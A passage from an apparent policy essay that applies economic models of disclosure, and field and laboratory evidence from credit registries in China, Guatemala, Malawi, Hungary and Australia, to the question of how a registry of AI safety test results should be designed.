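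Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of data but can't misreport them. A buyer who can detect that something is missing assumes it is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best strategy is to disclose everything.

On this argument, good test results come out voluntarily, followed by the mediocre ones, until only the worst developer has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, reviewed the research and listed the assumptions behind it:

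- Quality has a single, well-defined dimension.
- Sellers know their own quality completely, and buyers don't.
- Disclosure costs nothing.
- The market has either one seller or many competing ones, with no strategic moves between rivals.
- Buyers will pay something for any improvement in quality.
- Buyers all want the same thing.
- Buyers draw the right conclusion from silence.
- Everyone knows how quality varies across the market.

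Several of these assumptions are doubtful for AI safety. A model can do well on tests of biological risk and badly on tests of cybersecurity. Publishing a result can also have drawbacks for a developer, if only because the details might help someone misuse the model. When disclosure has drawbacks, only sellers above some level of quality disclose. Dranove and Jin observe that hospitals with high rankings often advertise them while average ones remain silent. Buyers don't always draw the right conclusion from a seller's silence. Restaurants have usually not publicized their hygiene reports until regulation required it, and diners kept eating there.

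An entire industry can also prefer not to disclose safety information. Cigarette makers have been reluctant to discuss long-term harm even when their own brand is less harmful than others, because the subject puts people off smoking altogether. An AI company might similarly hesitate to advertise that its model is less likely than a rival's to help someone build a weapon. A company with a good result may also worry that publishing this year will oblige it to publish next year, when the result could be worse.

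For a registry, the most important assumption is that readers know the seller has results. In Grossman's model, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. If some sellers never count, a seller who counted and found none can stay silent and pass for one of them.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, worked out how far this protects firms with bad results. In the model, each firm can pay to learn h, the harm that its product should be expected to cause. Consumers can't tell a firm that never tested from one that tested and is hiding the result, so they treat every silent firm as having an expected harm of s, where

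s = qE(h) + (1 − q)E(h | h ≥ s)

E(h) is the average harm across all products, and q is the share of silent firms that never tested. The last term is the average harm among firms that know their product's harm is s or more and so have a reason to hide it. Average harm among silent firms is higher than E(h) but lower than the harm from the worst of them, so the worst firms gain by staying silent.

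For example, suppose harm is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and half of the firms have tested. Then s is about 59, so firms that found a lower figure publish it and the other 41% of tested firms withhold their results. If 99% of firms have tested, s rises to 91 and only 9% of tested firms withhold their results. Unravelling is complete only when all firms have tested and everyone knows that they have.

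Readers can be fairly sure that the biggest AI companies have run the standard tests. If one of them published a particular result for three models in a row but left it out for the fourth, an expert would be right to be suspicious. Readers have much less reason to suspect a small lab, or any developer when the test is new, because it is quite plausible that the developer never ran it.

### Whether a duty to publish reduces testing

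If developers hide bad results, the obvious remedy is to require them to publish every result. The difficulty is that such a duty makes testing riskier for them. The worked example shows by how much, with half of the models tested in every row:

| What readers see | Hazard after a pass | Hazard after a failure | Hazard with no test | Reward for testing | Reward for not testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
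| Failures only | 23% | 100% | 23% | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Every result | 14.6% | 100% | 30% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Whatever developers choose to publish | 14.6% | 41% | 41% | 0.81 | 0.59 |

In the bottom row, developers publish passes and hide failures. The models with no published result are the 500 that were not tested and the 90 that failed. Of these 590 models, 240 (41%) are hazardous. A developer gains 0.21 by testing, because it can publish a pass or hide a failure, and because staying silent without testing now looks bad. The gain disappears if developers must publish every result.

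Polinsky and Shavell found these same two causes. A firm that tests earns more when it may keep quiet, and a firm that doesn't test earns less, because consumers suspect it of hiding something. Let π(h) be the firm's profit when consumers believe the harm is h. Under mandatory disclosure, testing is worth

E(π(h)) − π(E(h))

which is the average profit with the result known, minus the profit when consumers assume average harm. Under voluntary disclosure, it is worth

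∫₀ˢ [π(h) − π(s)] f(h) dh

where f(h) is the probability density of each level of harm. This adds up the extra profit from results good enough to publish and includes no losses, because the firm conceals everything worse than s. The voluntary figure is always higher. The mandatory one is still positive in their model, because a firm that learns its product's risk can adjust its price, whereas in the worked example it is exactly zero.

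Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, put the point more starkly: "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose". The worked example shows how this can happen. Suppose the test is free. If publication is voluntary, developers test because doing so gains them 0.21. As more of them test, readers think worse of models with no published result, until every developer has tested and any model without a published result must have failed. Readers then know every result without a disclosure law. If the law requires developers to publish what they find, readers infer that a developer with no published result hasn't tested, so the developer can skip the test and keep the average reward of 0.70.

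Polinsky and Shavell showed that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better for society, but they couldn't find a simple condition that separates the cases. Their result therefore leaves open whether a registry should require developers to report failures. Voluntary disclosure leads firms to run more tests and publish more good news, which brings in customers who would otherwise have needlessly stayed away. Mandatory disclosure keeps customers away from products that a firm knows to be dangerous, and it prevents them from being too suspicious of firms that never tested.

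More good test results would seem to bring little benefit in frontier AI, since few customers are staying away. Disclosing bad results is worth more than in Polinsky and Shavell's model, because they count only harm to the people who buy the product, and a dangerous AI model might also hurt others. But firms in their model choose how much care to take before they learn the test result, so a test never leads to a repair. An AI developer that finds a hazard can often reduce it before release, and a rule that discouraged testing would also prevent those repairs. On balance, the argument for letting AI developers hide failures looks weak, but the effect of disclosure rules on testing still matters.

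Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, also found that voluntary disclosure encourages more testing, but concluded that it encourages too much. A seller may pay for a test just to get a better price, which moves money from the buyer to the seller without improving the product. In this model, requiring sellers to disclose benefits society, and only buyers may need the freedom to stay silent. Less testing is therefore not always a loss, though it probably is when the test could reveal a serious hazard in time to fix it.

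Shavell assumes that sellers, before they investigate, know no more than buyers. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* drops that assumption. If sellers already know something about what they are selling, mandatory disclosure no longer achieves the ideal result, and under certain conditions voluntary disclosure is better.

AI developers surely know something about their models before a formal test, which also affects the choice between registries. Suppose half of the developers are careful, with a 10% chance of a hazardous model, and half are careless, with a 50% chance. Readers can't tell them apart, so before seeing any results they still use the average chance of 30%. Under a full registry whose readers at first treat untested models as average, a careful developer tests because it expects 0.80 from testing (a 94% chance of passing × 0.854) and 0.70 from not testing. A careless developer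 expects only 0.60 from testing, which is less than the 0.70 it expects from not testing, so it doesn't test.

Readers should then realise that the untested models come from careless developers and estimate their hazard at 50%. A careless developer now gets only 0.50 without a test, so it tests too. This applies Grossman's argument to the decision to test. The argument fails at its first step under a failure-only registry, because readers never see who has tested and even a careful developer loses 6% of its expected reward by testing.

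A failure-only registry could also discourage developers from announcing passes elsewhere. In *No news is good news*, Marinovic and Varas (2016) modelled a firm whose value changes over time and which can be sued for concealing bad news. They found that the threat of lawsuits made the firm disclose less good news. Investors who trust the firm to reveal anything bad will take silence as a good sign, so the firm has less reason to announce good news. Marinovic and Varas still thought that stricter law could be an efficient way to get information to investors, so their result doesn't count against recording failures, though it suggests that developers may not volunteer their passes.

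Liability could make much of this unnecessary. If firms had to pay for all the harm their products caused, customers would expect full compensation and wouldn't need the test results. Polinsky and Shavell found that mandatory and voluntary disclosure work equally well in that case. Firms would still test to learn their own costs. But if firms pay only when they have been negligent, the original problem returns, because they take the care the law requires and so aren't liable for any remaining harm.

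### Requiring the test as well

The simplest way to stop developers from avoiding bad results by not testing is to require testing by law, as well as disclosure. Matthews and Postlewaite discussed such laws, and Polinsky and Shavell accepted that if a government could regulate testing perfectly, it should also make firms publish their results.

They doubted that regulators know enough to do this well. American rules require manufacturers to test bicycle brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one, and don't require them to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test fire resistance with a flame of a set intensity for 30 minutes, but don't have to test for longer or check whether the smoke is poisonous. A firm can therefore meet every requirement and still avoid learning about its product's most serious danger.

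If regulators leave gaps in the rules for mattresses, they will probably leave bigger ones for frontier models, which gain new abilities every few months. McKernon and colleagues declined to require particular evaluations for a similar reason. Still, a rule with gaps can be better than none. A regulator could require a short list of tests for known threats, and require developers to report the results of any other tests they run. The reporting requirement would then discourage only the voluntary tests.

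If every developer has to run the same test, a registry that lists only failures is as informative as one that lists all results, as it is for loans in Padilla and Pagano's model. So listing passes is most useful where testing is optional. Even when the test is required, a recorded pass shows that the developer ran it.

A milder rule would let developers decide whether to test but require them to disclose whether they had. This would distinguish untested models from tested ones, provided somebody could check the developers' claims. Polinsky and Shavell assumed that a private auditor can't establish that a firm has no results, whereas a government can demand documents and take testimony under oath. If they are right, even this rule would be hard for a voluntary industry registry to enforce, and a developer that tested, failed and claimed never to have tested might well go undetected.

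### Publishing the best of several runs

The passes listed in a registry can mislead readers if developers test in private and publish only their best result. In Milgrom's model, a salesman discloses everything when the buyer can detect that data are missing. In another version, the salesman reports only the most favourable information.

In the worked example, a hazardous model has a 60% chance of failing each run. Suppose the runs are independent, the developer makes n of them and it publishes one pass if it gets any. A hazardous model fails all of them with probability 0.6ⁿ, so it gets a publishable pass with probability 1 − 0.6ⁿ. A safe model always passes. The chance that a model with a published pass is hazardous is therefore:

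0.3(1 − 0.6ⁿ) / [0.7 + 0.3(1 − 0.6ⁿ)]

| Runs | Chance that a hazardous model gets at least one pass | Hazard if the developer publishes only its best run | Hazard if it publishes every run and all are passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| 2 | 64% | 21.5% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 92% | 28.3% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 99% | 29.9% | Below 0.01% |

When a developer has run the test ten times in private, a published pass lowers the probability that the model is hazardous only from 30% to 29.9%. The pass is almost no evidence of safety, even though the developer hasn't lied and the test is as good as before. Two private runs are enough to leave the probability above 20%, the limit at which customers stopped buying.

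The figures change if the runs aren't independent. A test that misses the same hazards every time produces the same result on every run, so repeating it doesn't help a dishonest developer or reassure an honest one. Most repeated tests probably fall somewhere between full independence and identical results. Developers can also vary the settings, wording or model version between runs, which gives them more chances of a lucky pass.

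The same thing can happen when honest outsiders do the testing. Dranove and Jin describe research on credit ratings in which each agency's estimate is unbiased, but the published ratings are too favourable as a group because sellers shop around and publish selectively. If a developer hired three independent evaluators, each using the test in the example, and published one pass, the hazard would be about 25%.

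Private repetition also harms developers that don't do it. Suppose half of the developers run the test once and report any result, while the other half run it five times and publish a pass if they get one. Readers who can't tell them apart have to treat every published pass as a 22% risk. A developer that tested once and reported the result loses the customers who wanted a risk below 20%, and its easiest way to compete is to run the test five times too. Registering the run in advance would help it prove that it had tested only once, provided somebody also kept count of any other runs.

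## Experiments on shared records and behaviour

Economic models can explain why a shared record might make people take more care, but this has to be tested. The difficulty is separating changes in conduct from selection. With credit, a researcher can do this by telling borrowers about the registry only after they have taken out a loan. The lender can't then refuse the loan and the borrower can't back out, so any fall in defaults must be a conduct effect.

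### Telling borrowers after they have borrowed

*What If Borrowers Were Informed about Credit Reporting?* (Liao, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment run in April 2017 with Quant Group, an online lending platform in China. The participants were 1,464 first-time borrowers who had just accepted a loan, typically about 3,000 yuan for three months at 6.8% a month. All received a text message confirming the transfer. For 332 of them, chosen at random, the message added that the central bank's credit registry would receive a record of their repayment or default.

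One lender funded all the loans in the experiment and had to report on all of them, so every borrower had a record. Few new borrowers could have known this, because contracts from lenders that didn't report used almost the same wording. The experiment therefore measured the effect of knowing about a record rather than the effect of having one.

Among borrowers who received the warning, a single sentence in a text message, 5.1% defaulted, compared with 11.4% of the others. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Liao and colleagues estimated that the warning reduced the default rate by 7 percentage points, more than half the rate among those who did not receive it.

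They also warned 1,189 of another 2,631 new customers after approving their loans but before the customers had accepted them. The default rate was 7.7% with the warning and 11.6% without it, a reduction of 3.7 percentage points after adjustment. A warning at this stage could also change who borrows, but Liao and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the effects of early and late warnings and concluded that the warning hardly changed the mix of borrowers.

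That conclusion is less secure than the one about the conduct effect. A rough calculation from the raw default rates puts the difference between the two effects at 2.4 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so a fairly large selection effect could have gone unnoticed.

Liao and colleagues tested whether the warning worked only as a nudge to pay by repeating both experiments with about 3,400 returning customers, who had probably learned the reporting policy from earlier loans. The warning made no difference to them. This fits the idea that the warning worked by informing borrowers, but there were also few defaults to prevent, since Quant Group had already barred customers who had defaulted before and only about 4% of returning customers defaulted.

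An American experiment suggests that a reminder can help too, since most of the borrowers in it presumably already knew that lenders keep records. In *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2019) studied more than 400,000 people with student loans and told some of them that they could look up their FICO score, a widely used credit rating. Those who were told made fewer late payments, and their scores rose.

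### A registry that borrowers didn't know about

Genesis Empresarial, a Guatemalan lender that makes small loans to poor people, connected its branches to a new credit registry called Crediref in stages between March 2002 and January 2003. It didn't tell its borrowers, who learned of the registry only later, so any early change had to come from the lender.

de Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet (2006), in *The Supply and Demand Side Impacts of Credit Market Information*, found that the lender mostly used the bureau to choose better new clients and expel existing ones. The loans of clients who stayed changed little. Luoto, McIntosh and Wydick (2007), in *Credit Information Systems in Less Developed Countries*, estimated that arrears fell by one to three percentage points after the bureau came into use. Since the clients didn't know about it, this was a selection effect.

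In 2004 de Janvry and colleagues gave randomly chosen groups of borrowers, about 5,000 people, a course on how the bureau worked. The materials were mostly pictures, because nearly half of the lender's clients couldn't read. Borrowers learned that a missed payment would now count against them with other lenders, and that a good record could get them larger loans elsewhere.

Repayment then improved in the "solidarity groups", in which three to five people are liable for one another's loans. Part of the improvement came from borrowers changing their behaviour. Most of the training took place mid-loan, when it was too late to choose different borrowers, according to J-PAL's *The Supply- and Demand-Side Impacts of Credit Market Information in Guatemala*, a summary from a research network that runs randomised trials. But groups also changed their membership to improve their performance, so some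 of the later improvement came from borrowers choosing different partners. The other main limit is that the training covered only group loans, where members have a reason to watch one another.

Good records also helped clients borrow from other lenders. Experienced clients kept up their payments, but less experienced ones took on too much outside debt and their records got worse. *Adverse Selection, Moral Hazard, and Credit Information Systems* (2007) reports a similar pattern from a combined natural and field experiment. Lenders quickly gave more credit to borrowers who passed the bureau's screening, which caused some repayment problems, but the benefits of better screening were larger. A passed safety test could cause similar problems if customers took it as a reason to use the model for riskier work than the test covered.

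### Making a record hard to escape

Borrowers who can apply for their next loan under another name have little to fear from a bad record. This was a problem in rural Malawi, where many people had no formal identification. *Credit Market Consequences of Improved Personal Identification* (Giné, Goldberg and Yang, 2012) reports an experiment with 3,206 farmers in 214 clubs who were applying for loans to grow paprika. The researchers fingerprinted the members of about half the clubs, chosen at random. Every club received the same lesson beforehand, explaining that defaulters would lose access to credit and reliable borrowers could get larger loans.

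A total of 1,147 farmers borrowed, with an average loan of $117. Giné and colleagues predicted from the farmers' characteristics who was likely to repay. Among the fifth judged least likely to repay, farmers without fingerprints on file repaid an average of 66.7% of the loan, while those with fingerprints repaid 92.2%. Fingerprinting had no clear benefit for the other four fifths. Across all borrowers, the share eventually repaid was only 4.4 percentage points higher with fingerprinting, a difference that could have been due to chance.

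Farmers were fingerprinted before they took out loans, so Giné and colleagues couldn't fully separate changes in who borrowed, and how much, from changes in how borrowers behaved. Fingerprinted farmers were about as likely to borrow as the others, and loan officers treated the two groups alike. However, the riskiest farmers seem to have taken smaller loans when they knew the lender could identify them. Smaller loans can't explain the whole result, since these farmers' unpaid balances fell by almost three times as much as their loans did. They also appear to have spent more on seed and fertiliser for the paprika, though the estimates are imprecise.

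Malawi had no credit bureau at the time. Giné and colleagues told farmers that other lenders would be able to look up their credit histories, and this prospect alone changed some farmers' behaviour. The researchers expected the effect to grow as farmers saw lenders using the information. By the same logic, it could fade if farmers defaulted and saw no consequences.

### When a registry adds little

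A record may add little if the two sides already expect to deal with each other again. *Credit Reporting, Relationship Banking, and Loan Repayment* (Brown and Zehnder, 2007) tested this in a laboratory market where nobody could force a borrower to repay. Brown and Zehnder ran the market with and without a public registry, and with and without the chance for the same lender and borrower to trade repeatedly.

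In Brown and Zehnder's lending experiment, when every loan was a one-off and there was no registry, lenders rightly feared that borrowers would keep the money, and the market collapsed. Adding a registry raised repayment substantially, because borrowers expected a good record to get them further loans. When the same lender and borrower could trade repeatedly, the registry had a negligible effect on repayment, since borrowers who defaulted could already lose a lender they wanted to keep.

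Laboratory participants play borrowers only briefly, and real customers don't always behave the same way. The lending platform Quant Group barred defaulters and often gave reliable customers larger loans, and about 90% of first-time borrowers who repaid came back. Even so, the warning about the registry sharply reduced defaults. One likely reason is that the central bank's registry could affect access to credit cards and mortgages, which mattered more to borrowers than another small loan from the platform. A registry can therefore still be useful when borrowers deal repeatedly with one lender, if the record also reaches others who can offer them something better.

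A shared record also needs contributors. In *The emergence of information sharing in credit markets*, Brown and Zehnder (2010) used a later laboratory market in which lenders chose whether to share information about borrowers. Shared information helped lenders recognise good borrowers who arrived from elsewhere, but it also helped their competitors. Lenders shared significantly more when they knew less about their borrowers. Competition reduced sharing, though Brown and Zehnder described this effect as of second-order importance in an earlier version of the paper.

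Competition seems to have mattered more in China. According to Liao and colleagues, lending platforms there didn't trust one another enough to share customers' records, and no private credit bureau existed in 2017. So the laboratory result gives little reason to expect rival AI companies to pool their test results voluntarily.

### Failures alone or passes as well

In each of these experiments, subjects could benefit from a good record as well as suffer from a bad one. No known experiment has compared a registry that records only failures with a full one while keeping everything else the same.

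| Experiment | Good performance | Bad performance |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and Zehnder, laboratory | A good record, which borrowers expected to improve their access to credit | A default, which put that access at risk |
| de Janvry and colleagues, Guatemala | Good repayment, alongside current debts | Late payments and defaults |
| Giné and colleagues, Malawi | Good standing, which could earn larger loans | Defaults, which led to exclusion |
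| Liao and colleagues, China | On-time repayments, kept for two years | Defaults, kept for five years if later repaid in full |

Liao and colleagues sent borrowers a message that mentioned both repayment and default, so the 7-point reduction could have come from fear of a bad entry, hope for a good one, or both. They could have separated the two effects by sending some borrowers a message that mentioned only default.

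The platform could feasibly have run this experiment. If 7% of people defaulted after a message about defaults only, and 5% after a message about both, a study would need roughly 2,200 borrowers in each group to have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Quant Group had made more than 7.7 million loans by August 2017. The messages would have to be true, so the registry itself might have to treat the groups differently.

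Customers who received the warning before accepting a loan were 4.1 percentage points more likely to accept it, after adjustment. This suggests they didn't think of the registry only as an extra punishment for default, which should have made them less likely to accept. People with credit cards didn't respond to the warning. The increase came from people without a credit card, who often had no record with the central bank and so had the most to gain from starting one.

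Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the problem of developers avoiding tests. It suggests that people are more willing to do something that goes on record if a good result will count in their favour. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because the raw difference in acceptance was only 2 points and not statistically significant. A loan is also useful in itself, whereas a safety test costs the developer money and takes time.

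Giné and colleagues describe another experiment, which Karlan and Zinman ran in South Africa. After borrowers had agreed to a loan, the lender told some of them that the interest rate on future loans would depend on how they repaid this one. Repayment improved, and because these borrowers had already agreed to the loan, the improvement came from a change in their behaviour, not from a change in who borrowed. The prospect of better terms can therefore make borrowers more careful, but the lender in this experiment didn't share its repayment records with other lenders.

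### From borrowers to AI developers

The experiments support the idea that subjects must know about a record before it can change their behaviour. The evidence from Guatemala and China is especially good, because borrowers who learned of a registry behaved differently from similar borrowers who hadn't. It also seems clear that someone must act on the record, but none of the field experiments varied this. The borrowers responded to what they expected lenders to do.

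The 7-point reduction in China comes from comparing people who knew about a registry with people who didn't. Every large frontier developer would know about a safety registry without needing a text message. Lack of awareness therefore wouldn't be an obstacle, but the China result is also a poor guide to what a safety registry would do. Brown and Zehnder's comparison between having a registry and having none is closer to the question about AI, but it comes from a laboratory.

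Their finding about repeated dealing could apply to developers with large, long-term customers, who can already punish bad performance by leaving. But while a lender always notices when a borrower doesn't pay, a business that uses a model to summarise documents may never notice that the same model could help someone build a weapon. Long relationships therefore give developers less incentive to address hidden dangers than ordinary faults, so a registry can add more incentive to address the hidden dangers.

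The Chinese experiment gives a small reason to think a registry would add something even if journalists already report the failures. If customers still hadn't paid after a text message and a phone call, Quant Group contacted people the customers often phoned, to embarrass them into paying. It could do this to any customer, yet those who knew about the central bank's registry defaulted less than those who didn't. This suggests that a formal record can add to the effect of public embarrassment, at least when lenders use it to decide who gets credit.

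The effect in Malawi was largest among the farmers least likely to repay. If AI developers respond in the same way, a registry might most improve the behaviour of careless or little-known companies and have little effect on those that already test thoroughly under regulators' scrutiny. Careless companies are also the least likely to join voluntarily, so this benefit may depend on making participation compulsory.

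Large companies also have ways to influence their records that small borrowers, such as farmers in Malawi, lack. A frontier developer can argue over what counts as a failure, choose a more convenient test, run a test several times in private and report only the best result, or put pressure on whoever runs the registry. None of these experiments gave the subjects that kind of influence, so they can't show whether a developer would respond by making its models safer or by making its entries look better.

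## Credit registries that added records of repayment

Lenders in Hungary, Australia, Brazil and Finland could once see little more than an applicant's past defaults, until reforms also showed them loans in good standing. These reforms come closer than any of the experiments to a comparison between a registry of failures and one that also lists good results. The evidence is less clear than a randomised trial's, because a reform usually reaches every lender at about the same time and leaves no unaffected group for comparison.

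### What the reforms added

The extra information, which lenders call "positive", covers the accounts a person holds, how much they owe, their credit limits and whether they paid each instalment on time. Hungary started with debts, while Australia added both accounts and payment histories.

An on-time payment is reasonably comparable to a passed safety test, but a debt isn't. If an applicant owes five million forints and has never missed a payment, the debt shows that another bank trusted them and that they have coped so far, but it also leaves them with less income to repay anything else. A passed test has no such drawback. The closest equivalent to debt in AI is probably the amount of sensitive work that customers have already given a model, which isn't a test result.

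Debt records can also reduce defaults by showing a bank an applicant's other loans, so that it can offer a smaller one. The applicant then has less to repay, so default is less likely even if banks choose the same borrowers and those borrowers take no more care. VoxEU's *Bank lending and the sharing of borrower Information* lists this among the arguments for credit registries, since without them people can borrow too much by going to several banks. Similarly, a business that sees an AI model's poor test record might still buy the model but keep it away from its customer database.

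Better information can also raise defaults. *Adverse Selection, Moral Hazard, and Credit Information Systems* describes a credit expansion effect, in which lenders make larger loans and more borrowers fail to repay. It separates this from a screening effect and an incentive effect, which roughly match selection and conduct. The default rate after a reform reflects all three effects.

### Hungary's expanded registry

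Until 2012, Hungarian banks could look up only a person's past delinquencies. A law passed in 2011 expanded the registry, and from May 2012 a bank that received a loan application could also see what the applicant owed to other lenders.

A missing entry in the old registry was ambiguous, as it would be in a safety registry that lists only failures. A person with no entry might never have borrowed, might have repaid every loan, or might owe large sums to three other banks. The reform separated the last group from the other two. But it left out loans fully repaid before the change, so in its first months the registry was closer to a list of debts than a record of repayment, and a careful borrower with no current debts still looked like someone who had never borrowed.

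*More Data, More Credit?* (Briglevics, Karapetyan and colleagues, 2024) studied about 1.58 million registry checks that the 12 largest lenders made on loan applicants between February and October 2012. These lenders covered almost 90% of the market. The researchers counted an application as accepted if a bank made a loan to the applicant within 90 days of a check. Hungary's central bank published the study, and two of its four authors work there.

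The acceptance rate rose from 31.4% in the three months before the change to 39.6% in the six months after it. Part of that increase could reflect a change in who applied, so Briglevics and colleagues also compared each person's applications before May with the same person's applications afterwards, while allowing for differences between banks. This removes the effect of anything about a person that stays the same, such as general caution with money.

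Most of the increase disappears after adjustment. For applicants with no record of any kind, the raw acceptance rate rose by about 7 percentage points, but the adjusted increase was 0.8 points among people whose income was known and close to zero in the full group. Applicants with debts and no past defaults gained about 1 point at most. Raw acceptance also rose only slightly among people who applied in both periods, from 37.1% to 38.4%. Part of that rise may not reflect easier access to credit, because people tend to stop applying once a bank lends to them, so their last application is more likely to have been accepted than earlier ones.

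Loan sizes seem to have changed more. Briglevics and colleagues estimate that, among applicants with no past defaults, loans were 48% larger for people whose only debts were at the bank they applied to, 24% larger for people who also owed money elsewhere, and 7% larger for people who owed money only to other banks. Applicants with no record got loans about 8% larger.

These estimates are hard to reconcile with the simpler figures. The average loan fell by about 10% overall, and by about 2% among people who applied in both periods. Both sets of figures could be correct, because the adjusted estimates compare loans of the same type to the same person, but an increase of 48% is somewhat doubtful.

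Total lending fell after the reform. Briglevics and colleagues treat the larger number of applications after May as a sign of stronger competition for some borrowers, but they compare six months after the reform with three months before it. Per month, registry checks fell from about 252,000 to 138,000 and new loans from about 79,000 to 55,000. The reform may not have caused this fall. A government scheme had set off a rush to refinance foreign-currency mortgages that winter, and although the researchers started their sample in February to avoid it, some of the rush might have spilled over. They had no group of unaffected lenders with which to separate the two effects. They also ran a check on 2011, but they had to predict that year's acceptances from the applicants' characteristics, so it can't show whether banks became more or less willing to lend.

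### Who gained and who lost in Hungary

The pattern across borrowers is more convincing than the averages. If banks used the new records sensibly, people with small debts should have gained and people with large debts should have lost. The statistical model that Briglevics and colleagues fitted implies the following changes in the chance of acceptance for applicants with no past defaults:

| Existing debt | Owed only to the bank they applied to | Owed only to other banks | Owed to both |
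|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 forints (about €340) | +1.0 points | +4.8 points | +2.4 points |
| 1 million forints (about €3,400) | −3.9 points | +1.3 points | +0.5 points |
| 10 million forints (about €34,000) | −8.9 points | −2.2 points | −1.5 points |

(The paper reports much larger gains of 12 to 25 points for an average borrower. Those figures come from a part of the formula that applies to somebody who owes a single forint.)

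So some people lost access to credit even though they had never defaulted. This is good evidence that banks act on positive records, which is the first step towards a selection effect. It does not show whether borrowers behaved differently.

Surprisingly, past defaulters' chance of acceptance rose by about 5 percentage points at banks where they had no loan and by 9 to 11 points at banks where they already had one. One explanation is that banks had previously seen only the default, and the fuller record gave them some reassuring facts as well. A passed test might similarly help an AI developer with an earlier failure on file. That would be fair to a developer that had fixed the problem, but it would also make developers worry less about failing in the first place, which would weaken Padilla and Pagano's disciplinary effect.

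The comparison with AI doesn't hold for newcomers. Hungarian banks apparently suspected that some people with blank files had large hidden debts, so they were reassured when the registry showed that an applicant had none. Adding passes to a safety registry would instead make untested models look riskier. The Hungarian evidence therefore can't show whether developers would test more to avoid looking untested.

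A case from Chile fits better. Briglevics and colleagues describe work by Foley, Hurtado and others (2022) on a lender outside the banking system whose good records about its customers became available to a competing bank. The bank offered safe borrowers higher credit limits, and the original lender matched them. New borrowers, who had no good record, became somewhat less likely to get credit.

### Why defaults fell in Hungary

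Briglevics and colleagues also checked whether borrowers defaulted within six years. The table gives the estimated changes for borrowers whose income was known. The right-hand column leaves out people who applied more than once.

| Borrower | All loans | One-time applicants only |
|---|---|---|
| No past default, debts only at this bank | −2.3 points | −4.6 points |
| No past default, debts only at other banks | −0.7 points | −1.0 points |
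| No past default, debts at both | −1.5 points | −3.6 points |
| Past default, debts only at this bank | +5.8 points | −4.8 points (not statistically significant) |
| Past default, debts only at other banks | −3.4 points | −7.9 points |
| Past default, debts at both | +3.8 points | −4.8 points |

Defaults fell among borrowers with clean histories in both samples. Among past defaulters who returned to a bank they already owed, the result depends on the sample. Briglevics and colleagues prefer the sample of one-time applicants because someone who defaults and applies again would otherwise appear twice, and the first default would affect how the second loan is classified. Their concern is reasonable, but repeat applicants may be in financial trouble, and the reform could have changed who needed to apply again. It would be unwise to rely on either figure for past defaulters.

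For borrowers with clean histories, the estimates don't formally separate selection from conduct as the cause of the fall, because defaults are too rare for the researchers to compare each borrower with themselves. The timing of the loans helps distinguish the two, though. A loan from March 2012 and a loan from July 2012 differ in what the bank could see when it approved them. But the borrower who took the March loan still spent nearly all of the next six years under the new registry, with other banks able to see the debt. If the fuller record made people more careful about repaying, it should have affected both borrowers, and the effect would largely cancel out of the comparison.

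The fall in defaults therefore probably came from banks choosing different borrowers or offering them different loans. There could also have been a conduct effect, but this design would mostly miss it. A researcher could look for one by checking whether late payments on loans already running in early 2012 became rarer after May. The banks couldn't have used the new records to screen those borrowers, so the test would work like the Chinese experiment. The researcher would need a comparison group because the economy also changed that year.

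### Scores in Australia

Australia's reform came closer to recording the equivalent of passed safety tests. Its credit bureaus had mostly held records of defaults and credit applications. Under "comprehensive credit reporting", they also receive a person's account holdings and monthly repayment record. Participation was at first voluntary for lenders, and the government moved to make it compulsory in 2018.

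*The Impact of the Introduction of Positive Credit Reporting* (Grant, 2019) uses data from illion, one of the country's three major credit bureaus, on 383,221 people who applied for credit between July and October 2018. Each person had two credit scores from the same moment, one based only on negative information and one that also used positive records. The two scores differ only in the information used, so changes in the economy don't affect the comparison.

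The positive records raised the score of 67.5% of applicants, by about 60 points on average, and lowered it for the other 32.5%, by about 92 points. The bureau calibrated the two kinds of score so that a given number means the same risk under both. Whole groups of people moved past the levels that matter to lenders:

- At 600, roughly where lenders start to treat somebody as a good risk, 8.02% of applicants moved above the line and 5.27% fell below it.
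- At 720, which gives access to better products, the share of applicants above the line grew by 11.13 percentage points.
- At 480, the share above the line shrank by 3.03 points, so there were more people at the bottom too.

Among the products Grant looked at, people with scores above 600 could choose from more than twice as many personal loans, with interest rates about 4 percentage points lower, and more than seven times as many credit cards. The people who crossed 600 were disproportionately young, on low incomes or living in areas that lenders considered risky. Many of them had probably been paying their bills before, but lenders could not see this under the old system.

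Recording passed safety tests as well as failures could help small AI developers in a similar way. A little-known company whose models did well would gain most from a full registry, because customers already have other reasons to trust a famous one. But the third of credit applicants whose scores fell had benefited from a registry that left out part of their record, and a full safety registry would likewise hurt some developers. For example, a company that does just well enough to avoid listed failures may prefer that nobody record how often its rivals pass.

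Grant's results show that lenders could choose borrowers better, but not whether they did, so they establish neither a selection effect nor a conduct effect. Grant points out that the reform doesn't in itself change anyone's underlying risk, and expects borrowers to become more disciplined to protect their scores, but comparing two scores taken at the same moment can't test that. The sample also included only people with a comprehensive record, at a stage when many smaller lenders had yet to join. illion, which supplied the data, has a commercial interest in the use of its scores, although this doesn't mean the figures are wrong.

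### Simulations of lenders' decisions

Before the Australian reform, researchers tried to predict its effects by simulation. The usual method starts with credit files of people whose later repayments are known. The researcher scores each file with and without the positive records, assumes that a lender would accept everyone who scores above a cut-off, and counts the defaults among those accepted.

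In a hypothetical example, a lender has 100 applicants, ten of whom will default, and wants to make 80 loans. Using only negative records, it refuses 20 applicants, including four of the defaulters, and six of the 80 loans go bad (7.5%). With positive records added, it refuses seven of the defaulters, and only three loans go bad (3.75%). The lender could instead accept more people while keeping its old default rate.

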